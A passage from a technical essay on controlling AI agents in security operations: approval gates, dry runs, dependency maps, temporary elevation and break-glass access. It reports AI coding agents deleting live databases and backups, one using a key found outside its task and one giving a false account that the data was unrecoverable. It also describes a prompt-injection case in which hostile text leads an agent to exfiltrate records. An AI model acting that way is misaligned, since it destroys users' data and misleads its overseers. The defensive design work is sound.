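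These instructions failed because they were only part of the model's input. They may have made a deletion less likely, but nothing outside the model checked whether it had followed them. The agent had access to the database, so the deletion went through.

Most of the details come from Lemkin's posts, although Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion. The agent's claim that it had "panicked" is poor evidence of the cause, for the same reason that a model's confidence score is poor evidence of accuracy. The agent also told Lemkin he couldn't restore the data, but he then restored it.

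Replit responded with changes outside the prompt. NDTV reports that Masad announced an automatic separation between development and live databases "to prevent this categorically", and a mode in which the agent can only plan. An agent that can reach only the development database can't delete the live one, whatever commands it writes.

A SOC can't separate its agent from live systems so completely, because live systems are what it has to protect. It can keep the credentials for changing them away from the agent:

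1. The agent can read logs and submit proposals, but has no credentials for response actions.
2. A separate program, the gate, saves each proposal and shows it to an approver.
3. The approver logs in to the gate with their own account and decides.
4. The gate checks that the approval matches the saved proposal, has not expired and has not already led to an action.
5. The gate sends the command to the EDR software or the directory of accounts, using credentials that the agent can't read.

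Under this arrangement, a model that doesn't follow its instructions can submit a bad proposal but can't execute it. Elastic's workflows support the last step by keeping passwords and keys in a separate connector instead of the workflow file.

An approval step controls only the credentials placed behind it, and an agent may find others. In April 2026, a coding agent used a single command to delete the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* gives the founder's account. The agent had been working on a test system, and according to a report collected by the AI Incident Database, it found the key it used in a file unrelated to its task. An approval step in the agent's own software would not have stopped anyone else who found that key. The hosting company's system accepted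 the key, so the company could have refused the deletion unless it was separately approved.

Permissions can also override a product's default settings. In December 2025, Amazon's coding tool Kiro was involved in an outage of one AWS service. AWS told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. Amazon blames the misconfigured role and says any tool could have caused the same problem. The Financial Times gave more weight to the AI and, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, reported that the tools had an operator's permissions without mandatory review by a colleague. Amazon now requires that review for access to live systems, which is a sensible fix under either account.

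### When nobody answers

If nobody answers a request, the software can refuse the action, escalate the request to someone else, or act anyway. AWS recommends escalating to a second reviewer or a manager, then falling back on a safe option, usually blocking the action. Elastic warns companies never to treat silence as approval.

An approval request also needs a time limit. Elastic's approval step waits indefinitely by default, so any authorised reviewer could approve Monday's request on Friday. Elastic recommends a list of waiting requests that shows their age, severity and target. A session can also end before the reviewer answers. AWS's AgentCore service ends it after 15 minutes if the agent's code stops responding to status checks while it waits. Nothing harmful runs, but the reviewer may answer a request that no longer exists.

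If no one answers an approval request, refusing the action is safe only if delaying it is safe, so the best default depends on the action. The following table gives one reasonable policy.

| Proposal | If nobody answers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate an employee's laptop | Act, then release it automatically after a few hours | A mistake affects one person, while an intruder could spread |
| Isolate the payroll server | Escalate, then block only the suspicious destination | This may stop the transfer without stopping the pay run |
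| Isolate a domain controller | Escalate, then refuse | A mistake could lock out the whole company |
| Disconnect a plant controller | Refuse and phone the control room | The SOC can't judge the physical effects |
| Restore a server from a backup | Refuse | Restoring can destroy evidence and recent work, and can usually wait |

The narrower block on the payroll server needs its own standing approval, granted before the incident. Blocking one outside address could still interrupt a legitimate backup, but the company could rerun the backup the next day.

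If the AI acts when an approval request expires unanswered, humans are supervising it rather than confirming its actions. A company that allows this for laptops should decide in advance how many the AI may isolate. Otherwise, an attacker could flood reviewers with alerts so that the AI isolates machines as the requests expire. If the company treats expired requests as refusals instead, the same flood could delay containment.

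### What SOCpilot found

*SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models follow a SOC's rules when they write response plans. The researchers used 200 closed incidents from one financial-sector SOC, mostly malware and suspicious activity. They chose incidents for variety, so the set doesn't show how common each type is.

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each wrote two plans per incident, one with the SOC's rules in the prompt and one without, for 800 in total. The plans, which the models did not execute, could include five actions: collecting forensic evidence, isolating a machine, resetting administrator passwords, blocking an outside address and restoring a machine.

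The rules came in three types:

- A mandatory rule required containment when the logs contained a clear sign that an intruder was controlling a machine remotely.
- An ordering rule required evidence collection before restoring a machine.
- Two approval rules covered restoring and isolating a machine.

A verifier then checked each plan. Like Agent-Lock's rule engine, it contained no language model. It could add a mandatory action, insert a missing earlier step or remove an action that lacked approval. In the main test it only removed actions, because no incident triggered the mandatory-action rule and no plan broke the ordering rule.

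| Who wrote the plans | Broke a rule, no rules in prompt | Broke a rule, rules in prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 47% |

The same rules made Claude's plans much worse by this measure and GPT's slightly better. Claude proposed restoring a machine in 65 of 200 plans without the rules and in 173 with them. The researchers call the change for GPT borderline. They did not test why the models differed. The added text named restoring a machine as an action that needs approval, which may have led Claude to propose it more often. The models also had to answer with a plain list of actions, so a plan to restore the machine once someone approves could only be written as "restore". Either way, adding a policy to a prompt did not reliably produce plans that followed it.

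The verifier removed 466 actions that had no recorded approval: 431 restorations and 35 isolations. It changed 56% of the plans. In three reruns, restoration violations ranged from 422 to 435, and isolation violations stayed at 35.

The analysts' own plans broke no rules in any of the 200 incidents, but the data made this almost inevitable, so it is little evidence of an advantage over the models. The researchers had no approval logs. They used fixed mapping rules to translate the analysts' recorded tasks into the five actions, and these rules also supplied the approval for isolating a machine. The records contained no restorations. It was therefore almost impossible for the analysts' plans to break either approval rule, even if some analysts had isolated machines without asking anyone.

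Missing records also affect the models' results. The paper's counts imply that the analysts isolated a machine in 191 incidents, and that the models proposed the same isolation about 720 times in their plans for those incidents. The verifier removed none of these proposals. All 35 isolations it removed came from the nine incidents in which the analysts had isolated nothing. The isolation test therefore measured disagreement with the analysts more than a lack of approval. The data could not contain an approval for restoring a machine, so every proposal to restore one counted as a violation.

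Barbieri and colleagues acknowledge that some actions may have been acceptable given information the SOC kept private. They treat an action as unapproved unless outsiders could see the approval. This makes the test easy to check, but the 466 removals therefore don't measure how often anyone would have skipped an approval. Every proposal is unapproved until someone approves it, so a missing approval at that stage is not yet a failure.

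The same limitation applies to the finding that the verifier never removed an action the analysts had taken. It removed only actions that the models alone had proposed, so it had no chance to remove a useful step that the analysts shared. It also couldn't detect most omissions. The models left out about two-thirds of the administrator password resets the analysts had carried out, and no rule covered them.

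SOCpilot can also send unapproved actions to a person instead of removing them, which is closer to human confirmation. In this test, this would have produced 466 requests from 800 plans. With the rules in its prompt, Claude alone would have produced 182 requests from 200 plans. A SOC would probably want to reduce unnecessary restoration proposals before sending them all to analysts.

### Two-person approval and the Stryker attack

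Two-person approval requires a second authorised person to agree to the first person's request. It can stop both an attacker who has taken over an administrator's account and an administrator who makes a mistake.

The March 2026 attack on Stryker, an American medical technology company, shows how much damage someone may be able to do with one account. The attackers were people, not a malfunctioning AI agent. TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack* reports that Check Point Research attributed the attack to Handala, a hacking group linked to Iran. The attackers reportedly used Intune, Microsoft's software for managing company devices, to wipe devices remotely. They didn't need malware, because wiping is an ordinary feature of Intune. TechTarget's *News brief* reports that the attack disrupted ordering, manufacturing and shipping.

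The number of wiped devices is uncertain. TechRadar's *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices* quotes Handala's claim of more than 200,000 systems, servers and mobile devices. An unnamed source told the news site BleepingComputer that the attackers wiped nearly 80,000 devices within three hours. The source also said that they had taken over an administrator's account and used it to create a new Global Administrator. The security company SOCRadar notes that Stryker has not publicly confirmed this sequence.

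A week after the attack, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA (2026), advised companies to give administrators only the permissions they need and to use login methods that resist phishing. It also advised them to require approval from a second administrator account for high-impact actions such as wiping devices. CISA did not say whether Stryker had such a requirement at the time.

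Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval* explains how this works in Intune. An administrator submits a change with a reason, and someone using a different account in an approver group accepts or rejects it. The first administrator must then select "Complete" before Intune makes the change. Nobody, including a Global Administrator, can approve their own request. Requests expire after three days without further action.

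The feature is better suited to planned changes than emergencies, because Intune doesn't notify approvers of new requests. Microsoft advises administrators to contact an approver directly if a change is urgent. Companies also need to give the approver group its own role before they require approval for changes to administrator roles. Otherwise, they may be unable to assign that role until they delete the approval policy.

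The device actions covered by the Intune feature are wiping, retiring and deleting. It doesn't cover isolation, which analysts carry out through Defender, so isolating the payroll server would need a separate gate.

According to Microsoft, an application can submit a request through Intune's programming interface, but only an administrator account with an interactive login can give the second approval. An AI agent that uses the interface can therefore propose a wipe but not approve it. This protection would fail if the agent could also operate a browser in which an approver had already logged in.

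A second approval helps only if the two identities are independent. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of taking over any one administrator account in a year. The chance of taking over two specific, independent accounts is 0.04%. But if the first account can create the second, reset its password or add it to the approver group, the chance of controlling both is still about 2%. In the Stryker case, the attackers reportedly created a Global Administrator account, which can normally create other accounts and manage groups. Intune stops administrators from approving their own requests by comparing accounts, so it can't detect that one attacker controls both.

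Companies can make the accounts more independent by giving them to different people, who log in from different devices with their own security keys. They also need to stop any single administrator from changing who belongs to the approver group. If an AI agent proposes the action, it must not have access to either account. The second approver should also check the original records, because two people who rely on the same AI summary can make the same mistake.

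## Dry runs: showing the effects before acting

An approver can read every field of a proposal and still not know what the action would do. "Isolate the payroll server until 05:00" specifies a machine and a time, but not the programs that would stop working. A dry run should show these effects before the approver decides.

Software makers use "dry run" for four different procedures. A tool can print the command it would run, ask the target system to check the command without applying it, predict the effects from a model of the network, or run a whole policy for a while and log what it would have done. These procedures test different things, and a SOC that confuses them may mistake a correctly written command for a safe one.

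### Printing the intended command

PowerShell, Microsoft's language for administering computers, has a WhatIf option. Microsoft's *Common Parameter Names* defines it as writing a message that describes a command's effects without performing any action, but the message usually names only the operation and the target. Marquette's *Everything you wanted to know about ShouldProcess* gives the example of deleting all three files in a folder by typing an asterisk instead of their names. With WhatIf on, PowerShell prints one line for each file, including importantfile.txt, and deletes nothing.

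A dry run can catch a target that is wrong or too broad. If an AI proposed isolating every machine whose name starts with "PAY", the preview might list the payment terminals in the canteen as well as the payroll server. If the AI proposed isolating only the payroll server, the preview would add almost nothing to the proposal. It would not show whether the isolation would succeed or who relies on the server.

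WhatIf can also fail to prevent real changes. Programmers often package PowerShell scripts as modules, and a function in one script module doesn't automatically pass the WhatIf setting to a function in another. Two modules may each work correctly on their own but make real changes during a dry run when one calls the other. Marquette considers this very dangerous and advises programmers to pass the setting explicitly. A SOC should test its response scripts on a spare machine before trusting their previews.

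### Asking the target system to check the command

Kubernetes is open-source software that runs programs across a group of machines. Its original dry run ran on the administrator's own computer and never contacted the server that would make the change. Kubernetes' *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff* (2019) explains that this method therefore missed errors only the server could detect and changes the server makes itself, such as filling in missing fields.

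In the newer server-side dry run, the server runs all its normal checks on the request and stops before saving the result. It returns either an error or the object it would have saved, and a companion command shows how that object differs from the current one. Companies can add their own programs to these checks. If one of those programs might have side effects during a dry run, Kubernetes rejects the request.

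A server-side dry run can show that a command contains a mistake, that the requester lacks permission, or that a company rule forbids the change, but not how running programs would behave afterwards. Knative's developers, who make an add-on for Kubernetes, point out that the dry run starts no programs and contacts no external systems. A correctly written rule that cut a payroll program off from the network would therefore pass every check.

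Kubernetes requires the same permission for a dry run as for the real change, so an AI agent that can preview a change can also make it. A SOC that keeps credentials for response actions away from its agent should have the gate perform the dry run and return the result.

### Predicting the effects from a model

HashiCorp's Terraform builds cloud systems from configuration files and keeps a record of the objects it manages. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform previews a change by updating this record from the live systems, comparing it with the configuration, and listing the changes that would make the two match. Somebody who edits one line might learn from the preview that Terraform would replace a whole server.

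The prediction is only as complete as the record. Administrators can skip the update to save time, but HashiCorp warns that the plan may then be incomplete or wrong, because Terraform ignores changes made outside it. When administrators restrict a plan to selected objects, HashiCorp's online service turns off its cost estimate, because leaving objects out would make the estimate misleadingly low, according to the company's *Run modes and options*. Security previews should likewise give no count of affected services when part of the map is missing.

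A Terraform plan lists changes to objects but doesn't show how those changes affect the people who use them. When an administrator restricts a plan to one server, Terraform also includes whatever that server depends on. A containment preview instead needs to include whatever depends on the server.

### Running a policy in report-only mode

Microsoft's login service, Entra, lets companies write policies about who can log in and under what conditions. In report-only mode, Entra evaluates a policy at each real login and logs the result without enforcing it. Each result shows whether the login would have passed, failed or required an extra step from the user, or whether the policy did not cover it. Administrators can view the effects over the past day, week or month.

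Report-only mode suits a standing rule better than an urgent decision about one server, because it needs real activity over time. A SOC could let its AI propose isolations for a month without executing any, then count the mistakes. Microsoft already offers something similar for login policies. An AI agent creates suggested policies in report-only mode, administrators review the projected impact, and the agent can then roll out a policy to one group of users at a time.

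The period matters because a one-week log will usually miss a monthly pay run. The log also records nothing after the policy's decision, so it can't show whether a user would have completed an extra login step or what would have broken after a program failed to log in.

Even in report-only mode, policies that require a compliant device can also make Macs, iPhones and Android devices repeatedly prompt users for a certificate. Microsoft advises administrators to exclude those devices from report-only tests of such policies.

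### The payroll server on a map of dependencies

None of these products' previews lists the business services that isolating a machine would stop. Software can calculate this list from a dependency map, which records the machines each service needs. Agent-Lock uses such a map. Suppose the manufacturing company's map contains five services.

| Service | Recorded route | With the payroll server isolated |
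|---|---|---|
| Pay run | Payroll server → bank gateway | No route |
| Payslip website | Web server → payroll server | No route |
| Management reports | Reporting server → payroll server, or reporting server → backup copy | One route left |
| Factory turnstiles | Turnstiles → badge server | Route intact |
| Staff e-mail | Laptops → mail server | Route intact |

The software fills in the last column by deleting the payroll server from the map and checking whether each service still has at least one complete route. Two of the five services have none. However, the proposal would end the isolation at 05:00, an hour before the pay run, and few people read their payslips at night, so an approver could reasonably conclude that the isolation is almost harmless.

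But the map omits the badge server's dependence on the payroll server. At 04:00 every night, the badge server deletes its list of employees and fetches a new one from the payroll server. The turnstiles depend on the badge server, so isolating the payroll server would stop three services instead of two. When the early shift arrives at 05:30, the payroll server is back online, but the turnstiles admit nobody because the badge server won't fetch another list until the next night.

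The calculation was correct, so better software would not have helped. Even a fairly good map will often have such a gap. If ten systems depend on a server and each has an independent 95% chance of appearing on the map, the chance that all ten appear is about 60%. A missing link can also exaggerate harm. If the map left out the backup copy, the preview would wrongly show that management reports would stop. But a missing dependency is more dangerous, because it gives the approver no reason to look further. The preview should therefore display "no recorded dependencies" instead of "no dependencies", and show when somebody last checked the map.

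The map also helps the company compare actions. If it blocks only the suspicious outside address, all five services keep their routes, which is a good reason to try that first. But the comparison has the same weakness. If the suspicious transfer is really a new backup that nobody recorded, the backup won't be on the map, and the preview will show the block as harmless.

### When a preview goes stale

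A preview describes the network as it was when the software produced it. If the preview appears at 02:15 and the approver answers at 02:40, somebody may have moved the payroll program to another machine or started the pay run early in the meantime. HashiCorp gives a similar warning about Terraform plans and tells teams to check the final plan again before applying it.

One remedy is to **execute only the saved plan**. Terraform can save a plan to a file and later make only the changes listed in it. It applies the file without another confirmation prompt, according to HashiCorp's *Command: apply*, so any approval has to come first. A saved plan fixes a whole set of changes in advance, just as binding an approval to exact parameters fixes a single action. The effects of those changes can still differ from the preview. If another system starts relying on the payroll server at 02:30, isolating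 the server will do more damage than the preview predicted.

The gate can also **recheck the preconditions** just before execution. A reply in the HashiCorp forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* explains how Terraform does this. Terraform's record has a serial number that rises whenever its contents change, and a saved plan includes the number from the time of planning. Terraform won't apply the plan if the current number is different. A change made by hand outside Terraform would not raise the number until Terraform updated its record, so this check could miss it. Kubernetes has a similar check for individual objects. A program can include in its update the version of the object that it read, and the server rejects the update if the object has changed since.

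For the payroll server, the gate could check that the name still refers to the same machine, that the transfer is still running, that the pay run has not begun, and that the map still lists the same affected services. If any of these has changed, the approver should get a new preview.

Finally, the preview should expire, because nobody can list every relevant change in advance. Suppose such changes happen at random, once every ten hours on average. The chance of at least one within *t* hours is 1 − e^(−t/10), which is about 5% after half an hour and 45% after six hours. HashiCorp's online service may discard saved plans that nobody confirms within a few weeks, a limit that may suit planned infrastructure work but is far too long for an incident.

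*Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose AI agent, notes that previewing every step may be impossible when later steps depend on earlier results. If the AI proposes isolating the payroll server and then disabling whichever account the investigation identifies, nobody can preview the second action until the account is known. The second action then needs its own preview and approval.

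### Using lookahead to filter AI proposals

Software can also use predictions to reject doubtful proposals before they reach a person. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, describe a method in which a language model predicts the results of its own suggestions. It works as follows:

1. The model reads the logs, a description of the system and the actions so far, then suggests several possible next actions.
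2. For each suggestion, the model predicts how much time the recovery would still take afterwards.
3. Ordinary software measures how closely the predictions agree.
4. If they agree closely enough, the software selects the action with the shortest predicted time remaining.
5. If they don't, it selects nothing and obtains feedback on the action it would have chosen, either from an expert or by trying the action in a digital twin, a virtual copy of the network. The model reads the feedback and makes new suggestions.

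The process repeats until the model judges the recovery complete, and a security operator receives the finished plan.

The measure of agreement is

consistency = e^(−β × variance of the predictions)

where β sets how heavily disagreement counts. The result is 1 when all the predictions are equal and approaches 0 as they spread out. The researchers used three suggestions, set β to 0.9, and required a consistency above 0.9. Predictions of 10, 11 and 12 give about 0.55, so the software would ask for feedback. Even 10, 10 and 11 give only 0.82. If the model predicts in whole numbers, all three predictions therefore have to be identical.

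The formula compares predicted times, not the actions themselves. Isolating the payroll server, disabling its account and blocking one address would count as perfectly consistent if the model predicted the same remaining time for each. If one suggestion is excellent and two are useless, accurate predictions will differ, and the software will hold back the excellent one.

Hammar and colleagues also prove a limit on how many bad actions get through. They call an action hallucinated if, like patching a weakness that does not exist, it doesn't reduce the expected time to recovery. They collected 100 sets of suggestions whose selected action was hallucinated, and chose a threshold that at most 5% of such sets should pass. The proof assumes that future sets of this kind are independent draws from the same distribution as those 100. A new kind of attack, or an attacker who plants misleading text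 in the logs, could break this assumption.

The 5% is the share of bad proposals that pass the filter, so more than 5% of the proposals that pass can be bad. For example, suppose a model makes 100 bad proposals and 100 good ones, and the filter passes 5 of the bad and 10 of the good. A third of the proposals that pass are then bad, even though the guarantee holds.

A second proof limits how much the model can lose while learning from feedback. If the model tries *K* actions at one stage of the recovery, its total expected shortfall compared with always choosing the best action is at most C√(|A| K ln K), where |A| is the number of possible actions and C is a constant. This bound grows more slowly than *K*, so the average shortfall per attempt shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that the model chooses each action with exactly the probability that the action is best, given the evidence so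 far, and that feedback is an unbiased numerical score. Language models are not guaranteed to choose this way, and the feedback in the experiment was a written explanation.

The experiment used logs from 25 incidents in four public datasets. The researchers wrote the correct response plans themselves, following standard procedures. They built their method on a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 that they had trained for incident response, and compared it with three much larger models from 2025: the full DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI o3.

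| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average actions to recover, full method | 12.02 |
| Average actions to recover, next best model | 16.21 |
| Average actions without lookahead or learning from feedback | About 21 |
| Hallucinated actions, with and without holding back | 2% and 6% |
| Average requests for feedback | 2.24, of which 1.13 were unnecessary |

The paper's first measure, "recovery time", counts actions rather than minutes, so a plan with fewer actions could take longer if one of them is rebuilding a server. The comparison is also uneven, because the method received explanations of why its actions would or wouldn't work, while the larger models appear to have answered without this help. Removing lookahead and feedback left the small model well behind Gemini, so the two together mattered. During a real incident, however, a SOC would need a faithful digital twin or an available expert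 to supply the explanations.

The main limitation for the payroll case is the definition of a hallucinated action. If an intruder is on the server, isolating it brings recovery closer and so is not hallucinated, even if nobody gets paid. Hammar and colleagues say users could add constraints, such as keeping services available. Those constraints would need something like the dependency map, because the model estimates its predictions rather than calculating them from the network.

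The method uses predictions to choose an action, and the operator sees the resulting plan. *From Control to Foresight* (2026) proposes showing people several simulated futures before the agent commits to one. An approver could then compare isolating the payroll server with blocking a single address. The paper presents this as a concept and gives no evidence that people would choose better.

### Whether previews improve approvers' decisions

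I found no study that tests this with SOC analysts. The closest evidence is an experiment on office tasks in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). In one scenario, a user allows an AI agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hostile text leads the agent to copy the full invoice records into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so an approver can spot the problem only by connecting the file with the earlier steps.

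The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and divided them among four approval screens. Each person judged six legitimate requests and six that broke the user's rules.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the command | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
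| Details, the user's rules and a full log of events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence in a short statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People who saw more information approved fewer unsafe requests, but they took longer and refused slightly more legitimate ones. The last two rows are the best test of a preview, because both groups had the same facts and only one saw the consequence spelled out. That group approved fewer unsafe requests, by an adjusted 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Stating the consequence probably helped, but the study was too small to establish this. It was also exploratory, with no analysis plan registered beforehand.

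The benefit disappeared for violations that depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 of these unsafe requests with either screen. This kind of violation matters most in the payroll example, where the turnstiles are linked to the payroll server through the badge server. A preview should probably show each step in the chain, not just the final result.

These results may also overstate the benefit of previews. The experiment assumed that every statement of consequences was correct, but a SOC's preview may rely on an incomplete map of its systems. Half of the requests were unsafe, so participants had more reason to stay alert than an analyst has when approving good proposals all night. Hossain and colleagues also cite an experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues in which a display helped people find an agent's errors faster but increased their false confidence. In Hossain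 and colleagues' own study, participants' confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the consequence statement than with the log.

People seem to want previews. Almost all the students in *Assistant or Actor?* were unhappy that the agent sent an e-mail without showing it to them first. This doesn't show how well they would have checked the e-mail.

Approvers may not read a preview. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 software developers who use AI coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command, without looking closely. The sample was not representative and the developers described their own habits, but the result suggests that a SOC can't assume careful analysts will study every preview.

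## Temporary elevation and break-glass access

After someone approves isolating the payroll server, the person or program that isolates it still needs the access rights to do so. If a company gave every analyst those rights permanently, anyone who took over an analyst's account would have them too. Just-in-time elevation and break-glass access both let people use rights they don't need in their daily work, but they suit different situations.

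| | Just-in-time elevation | Break-glass access |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Routine tasks that need extra rights | Emergencies in which the normal route is unavailable or too slow |
| Before use | The person gives a reason, and often someone else approves | The person decides alone |
| During use | The rights expire after a set time | An alarm alerts other people |
| Afterwards | Reviewers can check the log | Reviewers examine every use |

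Neither temporary elevation nor break-glass access replaces human confirmation. An approval covers a single action, whereas elevated access covers everything the role allows until it expires. An analyst who receives the right to isolate machines for 30 minutes can isolate the payroll server and every laptop in the company.

### The life of an elevation

Microsoft's tool for just-in-time elevation is Privileged Identity Management (PIM), part of its Entra login service. In PIM, an administrator who is eligible for a role has none of its powers until they activate it.

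Suppose the incident response lead has approved isolating the payroll server, and the night analyst has to carry it out. At 02:15 the analyst uses PIM to request a role that can isolate machines for 30 minutes, and enters a reason. Entra may require a second login factor, such as a security key, and PIM may require another person to approve the activation. The analyst then holds the role until 02:45.

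The reason an analyst gives for requesting access matters most later, when a reviewer compares it with what the analyst did. The reviewer can check those actions against "Isolate payroll server, incident 4127", but not against "urgent".

Compass Security's *Common Entra ID Security Assessment Findings* (2026) recommends requiring approval to activate the most powerful roles, such as Global Administrator, but not the roles that help-desk staff use every day, where constant requests would tire approvers and add little security. It suggests a maximum activation time of two to four hours for powerful roles and 10 to 12 hours for everyday ones. Compass Security often finds maximums above four hours for powerful roles, and users often don't choose a shorter period even when they can.

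A time limit on a role doesn't reduce its permissions. Someone who is a Global Administrator for half an hour can still change almost anything in a company's Entra organisation during that time, and isolating one server requires far fewer permissions. The company should therefore choose the role with the fewest permissions that covers the task before deciding how long to grant it.

Automated playbooks can also withdraw temporary rights as soon as suspicious activity appears, said Dan Brostron, an architect at the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, in a webcast summarised by SC Media. He recommends reducing a user's privileges as a milder first response than isolating their machine. This is sensible for most users, but a false alarm about a responder could leave them unable to release a machine they had just isolated.

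According to *Pim How To Use Audit Log* (2026), a record of changes to Microsoft's documentation, a single request ID links the log entries for one elevation, and PIM's audit history covers the past 30 days. A quarterly auditor would find about two-thirds of the period missing unless the company had copied the log elsewhere.

### Sessions that outlive the elevation

When an elevation expires, Entra removes the role from the account, but open sessions may keep the rights for a while. When someone logs in, Entra issues an access token, a signed digital pass that applications accept until it expires, typically after about an hour. An application that checks only the token could accept one issued at 02:44 until 03:44, even though the elevation ended at 02:45.

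When a company revokes someone's access, Microsoft advises it to make applications end their own sessions and refuse that person's Entra tokens, even ones that are still valid. A SOC should test this with its own response tools by letting an elevation expire and then using the same open window to try to isolate a spare machine.

Compass Security points out that PIM protects only the moment of activation and doesn't end existing sessions. If an intruder has already stolen one of the analyst's sessions, that session may gain the new rights when the analyst activates the role. Compass Security recommends requiring a fresh login for each activation, ideally with a phishing-resistant method, and restricting powerful accounts to particular devices.

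Commands issued during an elevation can also continue after it expires, because expiry stops new commands but doesn't cancel earlier ones. For example, Defender may still be retrying an isolation on an offline machine.

### What the exposure arithmetic leaves out

Companies often justify just-in-time elevation by counting the hours an account holds powerful rights. An administrator with a permanent role holds those rights for 168 hours a week. If the same administrator instead activates the role six times a week for 30 minutes each, the total falls to three hours, a 98% reduction.

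This ratio is a fair estimate of the risk from an intruder who gets into the account at a random moment and has to act at once. That intruder's chance of finding the role active falls from 100% to 1.8%. But an intruder who can stay in the account can wait for an elevation. If the six elevations are evenly spaced, one starts every 28 hours, and the probability that a session stolen for *h* hours overlaps with an elevation is (*h* + 0.5)/28, up to a maximum of 1.

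| How long the intruder keeps the session | Chance of overlapping with an elevation |
|---|---|
| A moment | 1.8% |
| 1 hour | 5.4% |
| 8 hours | 30% |
| 24 hours | 88% |
| 27.5 hours or more | 100% |

According to Compass Security, a stolen session can last up to 90 days if the company sets no limit, and the intruder can keep renewing it. Short elevations therefore won't do much good unless sessions are shortened too.

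The three hours are also an underestimate if tokens remain valid after the elevation expires. Each elevation could then last up to an hour longer, which could bring the total to nine hours and reduce the factor from 56 to about 19. The calculation also assumes that an intruder can't activate the role. If activation requires only a login check that the stolen session has already passed, the intruder can use the role all week. Requiring a second person's approval largely prevents this, unless the intruder also controls the approver's account.

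Hours don't measure harm, either. The Stryker attackers reportedly wiped nearly 80,000 devices within three hours, the weekly total in this example. A company can account for scope by multiplying the hours by the number of machines the role covers. Three hours a week of power over 5,000 machines gives 15,000 machine-hours, while a permanent right to isolate 50 laptops gives 8,400. By this measure, the permanent right is safer. The measure is still crude because it counts a domain controller the same as a laptop.

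### Who holds the elevated credential

When an AI proposes the action, the company also has to decide who receives the extra rights. It could give them to a person who then acts, give them to the agent for one approved action, or let the agent invoke break-glass access itself.

Giving elevated rights to a person keeps the agent's mistakes away from live systems and leaves a log entry with a human name. It is also the slowest option, since at 02:00 somebody has to wake up, log in, activate a role and type the command, and they may mistype it. The separation is lost if the agent works through the person's role, as Kiro did in the Amazon outage. An analyst who activates a role while an AI assistant has access to the same session may elevate the assistant too.

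Giving the agent the rights for one approved action is faster, and the permission can match the action exactly. However, a model that holds a credential for even five minutes can use it for something else, perhaps because of hostile text in a log. Giving the credential to the gate is safer, since the gate can use it once for the saved command and then discard it. The company may have to build this itself, because the usual elevation process requires a person to type a reason and confirm a login. The log should name the agent that proposed the action and the person who approved it. Otherwise, a reviewer may see only the gate's account name.

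The one advantage of letting the agent break the glass is that it can act when nobody answers and delay would be harmful. But the same model proposes the action and decides whether there is an emergency, so an attacker who can trick it into proposing a harmful action can probably also trick it into declaring an emergency. Review afterwards is also less useful, because it deters people partly through fear of consequences such as losing their job, which don't apply to a model. Reviewers can only change the model's rules or withdraw its access after the harm is done.

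*Service Principal as a ‘Plan B’ emergency access break-glass account* (2025), a blog post about Entra, comes close to this option but keeps a person in charge. It suggests giving the Global Administrator role to an application's identity, as a second way in when human accounts fail. The private key is stored on a physical security key and can't be copied from it. Every login raises an urgent alarm, and a separate system checks that the monitoring still works. Practitioners cast 817 votes on the idea and reached no consensus. Whoever holds the physical key decides when to use it. An autonomous agent would need the key connected all the time, which would remove this main safeguard.

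The gate should probably hold the credential for the payroll server. A domain controller is rare and important enough for a person to act on it directly. Agents rarely need break-glass access. A limited standing approval would be enough for isolating laptops at night, and the agent would never have to decide what counts as an emergency.

### Optimistic security

Break-glass access is named after fire alarms behind a pane of glass. Anyone can use one without asking permission, but the noise and the broken pane make misuse hard to hide.

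The computer scientist Dean Povey developed an early theory of this approach. In *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix* (1999), a companion to his paper *Optimistic Security*, he argued that security systems rarely consider the risk of refusing access. He imagined an employee who comes in early to print a proposal and finds that somebody has changed the printer's configuration. The administrator is away, and the employee isn't allowed to fix it.

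Povey divided actions into legitimate, questionable and dangerous. An ordinary system allows only legitimate actions. His "optimistic" system still blocks dangerous actions, but it also allows questionable ones, such as repairing the printer, and records them so that an administrator can undo any that turn out to be wrong.

This approach depends on three assumptions: most people behave well, questionable actions are rare, and an administrator can repair the damage. Povey turned the last assumption into a rule. The system runs an optimistic action only if somebody has certified another action that reverses it, and it records both in an append-only log. He built a prototype for Solaris that could roll back file changes.

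Isolating the payroll server would technically pass this test, even though reconnecting it wouldn't undo a missed pay run. Wiping a laptop would fail unless the company had a complete backup of it.

Povey thought that financial systems needed stricter controls because of fraud, and suggested that health care was better suited to optimistic security. Hospitals do let staff override access rules, but mostly to read patient records, which can't be undone, so they have to rely on warnings and later review. Lillian Røstad accepts this in her doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), because care is unpredictable and having the information matters more than privacy in a crisis. Ardagna, De Capitani di Vimercati and colleagues also consider break-glass necessary in emergencies, but call it a serious weakness that malicious users can exploit.

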